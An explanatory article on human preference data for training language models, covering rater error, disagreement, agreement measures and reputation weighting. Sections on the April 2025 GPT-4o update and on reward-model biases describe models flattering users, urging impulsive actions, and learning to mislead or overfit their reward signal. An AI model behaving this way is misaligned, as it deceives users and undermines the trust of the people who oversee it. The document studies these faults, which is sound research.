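# Crowdsourced human feedback for language models: errors, disagreement, demographic bias and contributor reputation

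## How people's ratings train a language model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. After training on an enormous collection of writing, the model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it answers questions unreliably. To improve its answers, developers ask people to judge them and then train the model further on those judgments. These raters include crowd workers paid by the task, contracted professionals, volunteers and ordinary users of the finished product. The records of their choices, usually of which of two responses they thought was better, are called preference data.

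The best-known way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, explains that the method is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce one. The model also learns from the faults in their judgments. Raters make mistakes, disagree, and seldom resemble the people who will use the model, so it matters how developers weight each rater's judgments.

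### One comparison, from prompt to changed behaviour

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had raters hold typed conversations with a model. At each turn, the rater wrote a message, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

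Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but still expected them to do little fact-checking, and saw that they often preferred responses with dead links. For example, a rater might ask for reading on a medical question and get two responses. The first lists three web pages, but none of the addresses works. The second has no links but explains what kinds of publication to look in. A rater who doesn't click the links might pick the first.

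The interface also let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference. They weighted the rest equally in training, using only which response the rater preferred.

These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number, r, meant to predict how highly people would rate that response. The bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, published by two statisticians in 1952. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, calls it the backbone of reward modelling:

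P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the reward model, partway through training, scores the response with dead links (A) at 0.8 and the honest one (B) at 2.0, the gap r(A) − r(B) is −1.2. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is then 1/(1 + exp(1.2)) ≈ 1/4.32, or about 23%.

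The rater picked A anyway. Training now adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable, raising A's score and lowering B's. The strength of the adjustment is one minus the probability that the reward model had given to the rater's choice. It had given A a probability of 0.23, so the vote for A has a strength of 0.77, more than three times the 0.23 that a vote for B, the more probable choice, would have had. The calculation is the same whether an unexpected vote comes from a careless click or from a rater who noticed something that others miss.

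Over many comparisons, the adjustments balance out, and the scores settle where the predicted percentages roughly match the raters' actual choices. Bai and colleagues tested this on comparisons not used in training. The match was close for reward models trained only on the helpfulness data, but models also trained on comparisons of harmful responses were slightly underconfident.

In the last step, which involves no raters, the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. If enough raters favored responses with links they never clicked, the reward model gives links high scores and the language model writes more of them, which users may well click.

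Bai and colleagues tested how far a language model can be tuned against a reward model before the scores become unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, tuned language models against one and scored the results with the other. The two reward models gave roughly similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the one used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was being fitted to one particular set of ratings and pleased raters in general less than its score implied. Even so, raters preferred the team's best model to professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers told readers to treat this result with caution.

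Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the language model's probability of producing each chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula again determines the size of each adjustment. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the published documentation of six model families, lists Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 among the later projects that used this simpler method.

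### Who the raters are

In the early projects, most raters came from crowd platforms, websites where people sign up for small paid jobs. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all the recent ones used crowd workers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork, or data vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Several projects treated votes on Reddit or Stack Overflow as preferences, so some raters didn't know they were raters. In at least 13 of the papers, the authors did part of the human work themselves.

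Chalkidis recounts that OpenAI hired only 40 contractors, through Upwork and Scale AI, for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. This is an efficient way to gather comparisons because a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but all 36 come from one person's reading of one prompt.

When developers buy feedback from a vendor, the two sides agree on detailed written instructions and the vendor recruits the raters. Lambert describes a smaller contract of this kind, worth about $500,000, in which the data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still working out what good data look like.

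Many of the people who provide this feedback are now professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for AI companies, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which works out to about $133 each. These payments cover all kinds of training data, not just ratings.

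Users and volunteers supply judgments without pay. A chatbot may show two responses side by side and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the responses of two models and may declare a tie. Lambert notes that products differ in whether they use such ratings to train the next model or only to evaluate the current one. Users generally cannot tell which.

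A few contributors can produce most of the data even when many take part. In the clearest published case, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of their data. Each accounted for 4% on average, so one worker's preference for long answers could affect one comparison in 25. The concentration later became partly deliberate, because the team reviewed these prolific workers and kept a "select" group of them for the rest of the project. No comparable figure exists for a current model. Mercor's payroll suggests that the pools have grown a great deal, but the size of a pool does not show how evenly the ratings are spread across it.

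### Human ratings in late 2026

Developers have since come to rely less on human comparisons. They have little need for people's opinions when a program can check an answer, for example by comparing a mathematical solution with the known result or by running tests on code. According to Lambert, preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Even some preference data can be produced without human raters. A developer can prompt a model once with an instruction to write only in lower case and once without it, then use a few lines of code to check which response follows the instruction.

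For tasks that no program can check, another language model can act as judge. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022, called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the model that produces the feedback. Chalkidis reports that models were generating most of the data by the time of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Developers can also give the AI judge a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria written by an expert or drafted by a model. The judge then marks each response against the list. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) builds reward models from rubrics for tasks without checkable answers, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) specifies what to reward for each prompt, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives the judge tools. Disagreement persists even when models replace people, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) examines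 both disagreement and confidence when rubrics serve as rewards.

People still help train language models by rating their responses. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The system card released with the company's Claude Opus 4.8 mentions workers engaged in "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares AI companies' policies. Businesses also pay for human comparisons to evaluate models. Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell these tests to businesses, according to Lambert. He says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies.

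As programs take over the tasks whose answers can be checked, a growing share of the comparisons left to people have no answer key. A rater's record is hardest to verify on those comparisons.

### What developers disclose

Developers used to disclose more about their raters. The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers of 2022 both reported how the researchers found their raters and gave some information about who they were. Chalkidis graded each model's documentation on a scale from 0 to 4 and found high-quality information in the early projects of only three families, GPT, Claude and Llama. In those families' later releases, such information declined sharply or stopped. Based on his survey, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) concluded in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that after 2022 the major developers "virtually stopped reporting" on raters' backgrounds or training. OpenAI published its full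 instructions to InstructGPT raters but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit with similar findings, scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure. Twelve items concern how a company acquires its data, and three of these cover data newly made by people: its source, the workers' instructions, and their pay and protections. Companies averaged 31% on the twelve items. IBM earned all twelve points, Anthropic three, OpenAI one, and xAI and Mistral none. These scores also cover web crawling and licensed text, so they are only a rough guide to openness about raters. Newer documents show little sign of change. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, but it is probably short, since it starts on the same page as the sections on training data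 and usage policy.

Without disclosure from companies, outside researchers cannot check whether a handful of people still dominate a dataset or how a company screened its raters. Most of the usable evidence on rater error and its remedies therefore has to come from academic experiments, open datasets and industry papers from a few years ago.

### The proposal: let the record decide the weight

Developers already screen raters when they hire them, but they use different criteria. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive content and ranking responses. Bai and colleagues selected workers for how well they wrote and did not filter on agreement. They conjectured that people who held interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of it. After this screening, every comparison counted equally, whichever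 worker made it.

Reputation weighting would give each contributor a score based on past work, with higher scores for better records. The training procedure would then multiply the push of each comparison by the score of the person who made it. In the example of the dead links, a rater with a weight of 0.5 would push the reward model with a strength of about 0.38 instead of 0.77. That is an improvement if the rater has a low weight because they approved links without opening them. If the weight is low because they disagreed with the company's researchers or with most other raters, it may reduce the influence of someone who was right, or who wanted something different from a model. The formula doesn't define what makes a record better, so the proposal needs to specify a standard.

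## Rating errors that average out and rating errors that do not

Rating errors are independent when one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's, as when raters misclick or lose concentration late in a long session. Errors are shared when many raters go wrong in the same direction, for instance because they consulted the same faulty source or mistook a long answer for a thorough one. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones, and a score that identifies careless raters may miss a mistake that everybody makes.

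### Flipped votes and majority votes

Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that a quarter of all ratings flip at random. Of every 100 raters, 80 mean to choose A, and 60 of them do. The other 20 mean to choose B, but 5 of them end up choosing A. So A gets 65 votes. Its margin over one half has shrunk from 30 points to 15, but it still wins. If p is the true share for A and e is the chance that a rating flips, then:

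recorded share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

When e is 25%, the factor 1 − 2e is 0.5 and the margin halves. When e is 40%, a fifth of the margin is left. The direction of the preference stays the same at any error rate below one half, as long as flips are equally likely both ways, but a smaller margin takes more data to detect. If errors reduce A's share from 80% to 65%, a developer needs nearly six times as many ratings to be equally sure that A leads. The reward model also learns a weaker preference, because under the Bradley-Terry formula an 80% share corresponds to a score gap of about 1.39 and a 65% share to a gap of 0.62.

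A developer who knows the error rate e can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that multiplies the usual training penalty for each comparison by 1 − e, subtracts e times the penalty for the reversed comparison, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 50%, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible, because the labels are unrelated to the raters' true preferences.

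When the error rate is above 50%, the factor turns negative and the option that should lose wins. More data then only strengthens the wrong conclusion. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) has a possible example from robotics, where researchers can compare people's choices with a known reward. In two datasets for a simulated hand that handles a pen, human preferences contradicted that reward 60% and 55% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Unless the excess is due to chance, the raters were judging by something that the reward didn't measure.

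Majority votes bring out the difference between independent and shared error most clearly. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such raters it is right 92% of the time. But if all five copy their answers from one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time too, and a thousand copiers would do no better. It doesn't take many copiers to spoil a vote of five:

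| Raters who copy the same source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Two | 78% |
| Three or more | 70% |

Once three raters copy, they outvote the other two every time, and the independent raters might as well have stayed at home.

Real preference data often contain no such vote. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that the standard method assumes that one rating per pair is enough. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, across many similar pairs. One rater's careless choice still averages out, but a fault that most raters reward remains.

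### Where independent errors come from

The familiar causes of rating errors are inattention, time pressure, fatigue, missing expertise and unclear instructions. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend precautions such as short tasks, practice rounds with feedback, and a small pilot study to find out which disagreements come from a badly designed task. They reserve the word "noise" for unwanted variation that hides the true label, and distinguish it from real differences of opinion, which the next section covers.

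Researchers can also screen for inattention directly. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), crowd workers labelled online posts about well-being. Every bundle of 30 posts contained three items that told the worker which label to select, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. This check catches people who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and lack the knowledge to judge.

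The same cause can produce either type of error. When raters who can't program compare two pieces of code, they may guess, in which case their errors are independent and mostly cancel. If they all judge by how tidy the code looks, they share the same errors, which don't cancel. Instructions can also cause both types. Each rater may misread vague instructions differently, but precise instructions that are wrong lead everyone to make the same mistake. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who classified television programs by how violent they were. Their strict rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

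The error rate e also varies from one comparison to the next. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on the content and on how the two responses relate. This is more realistic than a uniform rate, because few people would mistakenly prefer a rude refusal to a helpful answer, while many will misjudge which of two competent summaries is better.

### What wrong labels do to a trained model

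*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early experiment by researchers at Google. To know which answers were right, they trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled each pair according to the reward model's scores, reversed a chosen share of the labels to make them wrong, and trained the small model on the result with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model's responses scored higher than those of its starting version. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue.

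When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The (1 − 2e) rule suggests this is because going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 45% removes half of it. Training still helped a little at 45%, but at 50% it made the model worse than it was before training. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting version generally didn't help, but discarding the least confident comparisons helped with some types of noise.

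The models in that experiment are small and old, but newer measurements show the same general pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and replaced some of the labels with random ones. With half the labels random, the reward model scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks, a moderate decline. Some random labels are correct by chance, so fewer than half the labels were wrong in this case. With all the labels random, the scores fell to 0.532 and 0.452, which is about chance.

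Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, then trained two reward models on the result. Wu measured the margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model (86 million parameters), and swapping 33% halved it in the larger one (2 billion). Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, or how often they give the chosen response the higher score. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would investigate.

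Wu also had the reward models trained on swapped labels pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped data. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. But the model's own scores rose steadily as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have wrongly thought the responses were improving.

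Random mistakes can make a shared error worse, which the simple formula doesn't capture. In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. As the evidence about quality got weaker, the model relied more on length, which is an easy cue to learn.

Gao and colleagues and Wu seem to contradict each other on whether it matters which pairs the errors fall on. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 experiment, errors that clustered on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. It probably matters that Gao and colleagues' simulated raters were never worse than a coin flip, even on the closest pairs, whereas Wu reversed every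 one of the close pairs, as would happen if all raters made the same mistake on them. The harm thus depends on more than the overall error rate, which can hide a group of comparisons that raters consistently get wrong.

### The figure of 20–40%

Papers on noisy preference data often open by stating that 20% to 40% of the labels are bad. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *RE-PO* that this share of pairs in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent", and cite Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues compiled ten estimates from earlier papers rather than measuring the share themselves. Nine of these estimates concern AI judges or reward models, and only one, a range of 19–37%, describes human raters.

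That range comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Two raters picked at random agreed 63% of the time if ties counted as a choice and 81% of the time without ties, which gives disagreement rates of 37% and 19%. Gao and colleagues attribute the figures to crowd workers, but most of the raters were graduate students, whom the original paper counts as experts.

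The best-known error rate for human raters, 19%, is actually a rate of disagreement. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made errors independently, two raters would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong. Each would then need to be wrong only about 11% of the time for them to disagree 19% of the time, since 2 × 0.106 × 0.894 ≈ 0.19. The error rate is lower still if some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste, but higher if raters share mistakes, because two raters who are wrong together count as agreeing.

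A more recent attempt used software to look for suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a tool called Cleanlab on five popular datasets. It flagged these shares:

| Dataset | Who gave the ratings | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
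| HH-RLHF (from Anthropic) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

It is hard to believe that human raters were wrong 4% of the time on one project and 48% on another. The high figures cannot be rates of random flipping. If 48% of the labels in SHP had flipped at random, even a perfect judge would disagree with 48% of them, yet in one of the estimates that Gao and colleagues collected, a reward model disagreed with only 26%. Pan and colleagues' method probably explains part of the gap, because they worked with single responses instead of pairs, so a good response that lost to an even better one can look mislabelled.

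*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a range of 5–20% for most real data, which seems a more sensible working assumption than 20–40%. It is still an assumption, and nobody has directly measured the rate for comparisons without an answer key.

### Raters who ask a language model

Raters who use a chatbot may submit its judgment instead of their own. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimate of how often crowd workers use language models, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize an abstract from a medical journal. They trained a program to tell human summaries from machine-written ones, using summaries of the same abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed and others written by ChatGPT. The program was right 99% of the time in tests.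 It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written at an ordinary threshold and 15 at a very strict one, which is the source of the widely quoted range of 33–46%. The researchers also logged keystrokes as a check, and the program flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 46 summaries, and chatbots are especially well suited to summarizing. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found similar numbers in a bigger sample on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different deterrents. Asking people directly not to use a language model, and showing the text as an image so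 that they couldn't copy it, reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose summaries contained near-certain signs of use, such as leftovers from the ChatGPT interface, admitted it.

These figures are from 2023, and both the tools and people's habits have changed since. Between August 2025 and March 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who commission crowd work. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use in their data. That 44% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the share of workers in the earlier studies. It may well understate the problem, because the most experienced researchers, those with over five years of experience, noticed model use more often (60%). Nine of the 155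 disclosed that they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. In a 2025 survey that the paper cites, 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions to identify answers that might be AI-written. Nearly two thirds mentioned a style that sounded like AI, and as many mentioned suspiciously fast work. About a third had seen very similar answers from different workers. Only five had used detection software, which becomes much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text. Nearly all had expected the problem, and three quarters of those had taken precautions, usually warnings and attention checks, less often disabling copy and paste. According to the survey, a warning may also give workers the idea of using AI. 57% of the researchers excluded the suspect answers, while 14% treated them like any others.

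AI use is harder to detect in ratings than in text, because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and then clicks on it leaves no prose to analyze. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged workers who selected and copied a post, but concedes that no protocol can rule out AI use. The prevalence figures above don't cover choosing between two responses, so the rate of AI use among people who produce preference data is unknown.

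Raters who copy their judgments from the same model share its errors even if they never talk to each other, because they tend to get the same answer with the same bias behind it. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that looked machine-written scored 46% on a measure of similarity to one another, against 27% for the others. The language models used as judges in 2023 had strong biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* padded answers by repeating their lists in other words, and two of the three models tested rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases. GPT-4 did so in only 9%, but when it compared two very similar answers, it gave inconsistent verdicts in about a third of cases after the researchers swapped their order. Today's models are far better judges, but they still have biases, which they pass on to everyone who consults them.

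This can happen even when a worker isn't lazy. In the same study, the researchers showed raters GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from theirs. The raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

Individual raters may well become more accurate by asking a model. On Prolific, machine-written summaries preserved more of the essential keywords than human-written ones did. But the group can become less accurate when raters copy the same model, because their errors no longer average out. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and five raters working independently are each right 70% of the time. If they all copy the chatbot, each rater's accuracy rises by ten points, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 84% to 80%. They also agree perfectly, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of quality would rate them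 highly. A later section discusses whether more sophisticated scoring rules can detect this copying.

### Errors of taste and knowledge

Raters can make the same mistake without drawing on a common source. Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time on three quarters of comparisons, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where the worse response looks better. On average they are right 70% of the time. If they were equally accurate on every comparison, the majority vote of a panel of five would be right 84% of the time, but here it is right 79% of the time. Past a certain panel size, adding raters makes the result worse, and a panel of a thousand is right only 75% of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary comparisons right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong.

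Length, tidy formatting, flattery and a confident tone can make a response look better than it is. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* observes that reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or resources to judge what they read. Checking whether an answer is true takes more work than noticing that it is long.

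In Wu's experiment with human raters, one participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that tentatively mentioned the planet Venus. The software then displayed the other answer, which stated flatly that Lucifer is a planet, as the participant's choice. The participant didn't notice the switch and praised the answer as "specific and accurate". Wu also cites 2025 work by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people. If persuasive wrong answers earn high ratings, training will produce more of them.

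*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested such biases by comparing what people prefer with what reward models learn. It examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model answered 100 questions, producing two versions of each answer that were meant to differ only in that feature. The model rewrote the plain version too, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority counted as the human verdict. Four reward models and three commercial language models then judged the same pairs.

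The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. They favored the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The commercial judges picked the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, whereas people picked it about half the time. Raters who let such a judge decide for them would therefore choose flattering answers more often than they would on their own.

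When a feature stood alone, it had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clearly positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36), which complicates the usual account that raters fall for long, flattering answers. The models probably learned their preference from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the collection on which all four had trained, a response with list formatting won 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary data these features come mixed with others, and a response full of technical terms may win because its author, human or machine, knew the subject. A reward model can't easily separate the effect of the jargon from that of the knowledge, so it gives some of the credit to the jargon.

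Training then exaggerates this mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% share corresponds to a score gap of only 0.64. But when two responses are otherwise equal, the reward model scores the one with the list higher nearly every time, although raters picked it only about two times in three. This rewards the language model for writing in lists. Giving careless raters less weight won't solve the problem, since the raters who chose lists may have had a good reason for each choice.

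Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't depend on who the raters are, though it requires the developer to know which bias to correct and by how much. They added artificial comparisons in which a rejected response had been rewritten to show the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, where the models had not started out more biased than people.

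### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a bad model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a model's pursuit of human approval by catering to the quirks of the people who judge it instead of improving its answers.

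OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

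Before release, the update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favorable test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a shortage of ratings was not the problem. More ratings would have measured more precisely what people like in the moment. The few testers who disagreed with the users turned out to be the better guide. Still, it isn't clear that the users made an error, because a person who gives a thumbs-up to a pleasant reply is accurately reporting that they liked it. The rating is an error only against another standard, such as whether the reply is good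 for them, and OpenAI applied that standard only after the fact. The ratings also may not have been the main cause. OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user metrics are good, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In effect, it promised to rely more on a few people whose judgment it had reason to trust. Reputation weighting has a similar aim, but its success depends on how contributors earn their reputations.

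### Why agreement cannot expose a shared error

The easiest way to score raters is to measure how often they agree with the others. Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 comparisons. In 20 of these, one response has the dead links from the earlier example, and the other truthfully states that it has no links. Nine raters never click on links and always choose the response with the dead ones. The tenth clicks on them and chooses the honest response. All ten raters are right on the other 80 comparisons.

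| | Actually right | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 80% | 100% |
| The rater who clicks | 100% | 80% |

A score based on agreement ranks the raters in exactly the wrong order. If it then sets their weights, the one person who checked loses influence and the dead links win by a wider margin. The score would have worked well if the errors had been independent, because the majority is usually right and careless raters differ from it in different ways. Because the score is calculated only from the ratings, it can't show whether errors are independent or shared.

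Catching the nine requires information that the raters didn't supply. A gold question, which is a test item with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary work, would catch them as long as the person who wrote the answer had clicked on the links.

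## Why raters disagree, with each other and with themselves

Gold questions need a known answer, and most of the comparisons that developers still give to people don't have one. The obvious substitute is to check whether raters agree, but disagreement counts against a rater only when it comes from a slip. Two people can also disagree about a pair of responses because they read the prompt differently, because neither has a real preference, or because they want different things from a chatbot.

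### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. It flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who call nearly everything harmless will usually agree, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the two would agree if each gave the same mix of answers as before but spread them over the items at random:

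kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters sort two batches of 100 responses into harmless and harmful:

| | Evenly mixed batch | Mostly harmless batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmless | 40 | 80 |
| Both say harmful | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree (10 each way) | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
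| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the second batch, each rater says "harmless" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The 80% agreement figure does not show that the raters never agreed that a response was harmful.

Kappa can mislead too. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs of test items for a benchmark. One approved all 200 and the other approved 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Their kappa was zero, because when one rater approves everything, the agreement expected by chance equals the other rater's approval rate, which was also 99.5%.

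Kraus and Kroll advise against relying on percent agreement. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters and Krippendorff's alpha for larger groups in which not everyone rates every item, as is usual in crowd work. Both measures are 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

### Agreement rates in preference data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group of raters agreed 77.3% of the time. They came from the same vendors but took no screening test, and their ratings were not used for training. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. They called this poor, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

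Agreement is no higher in newer studies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two open preference datasets. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed chatbot responses, and the alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, despite attention checks. Three crowd workers who chose the more helpful of two responses in *SHARD* (2026) had a kappa of 0.48, and five raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had an alpha of 0.47. Some published rates don't measure agreement on the same item. For example, the 55.3% in *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes from raters who judged different outputs.

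Raters disagree partly because some declare a tie where others pick a side. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, this accounted for 63% of disagreements. When both raters picked a side, kappa was between 0.59 and 0.83. Raters also disagree more on harder comparisons. When OpenAI's researchers compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and 65% on the hardest.

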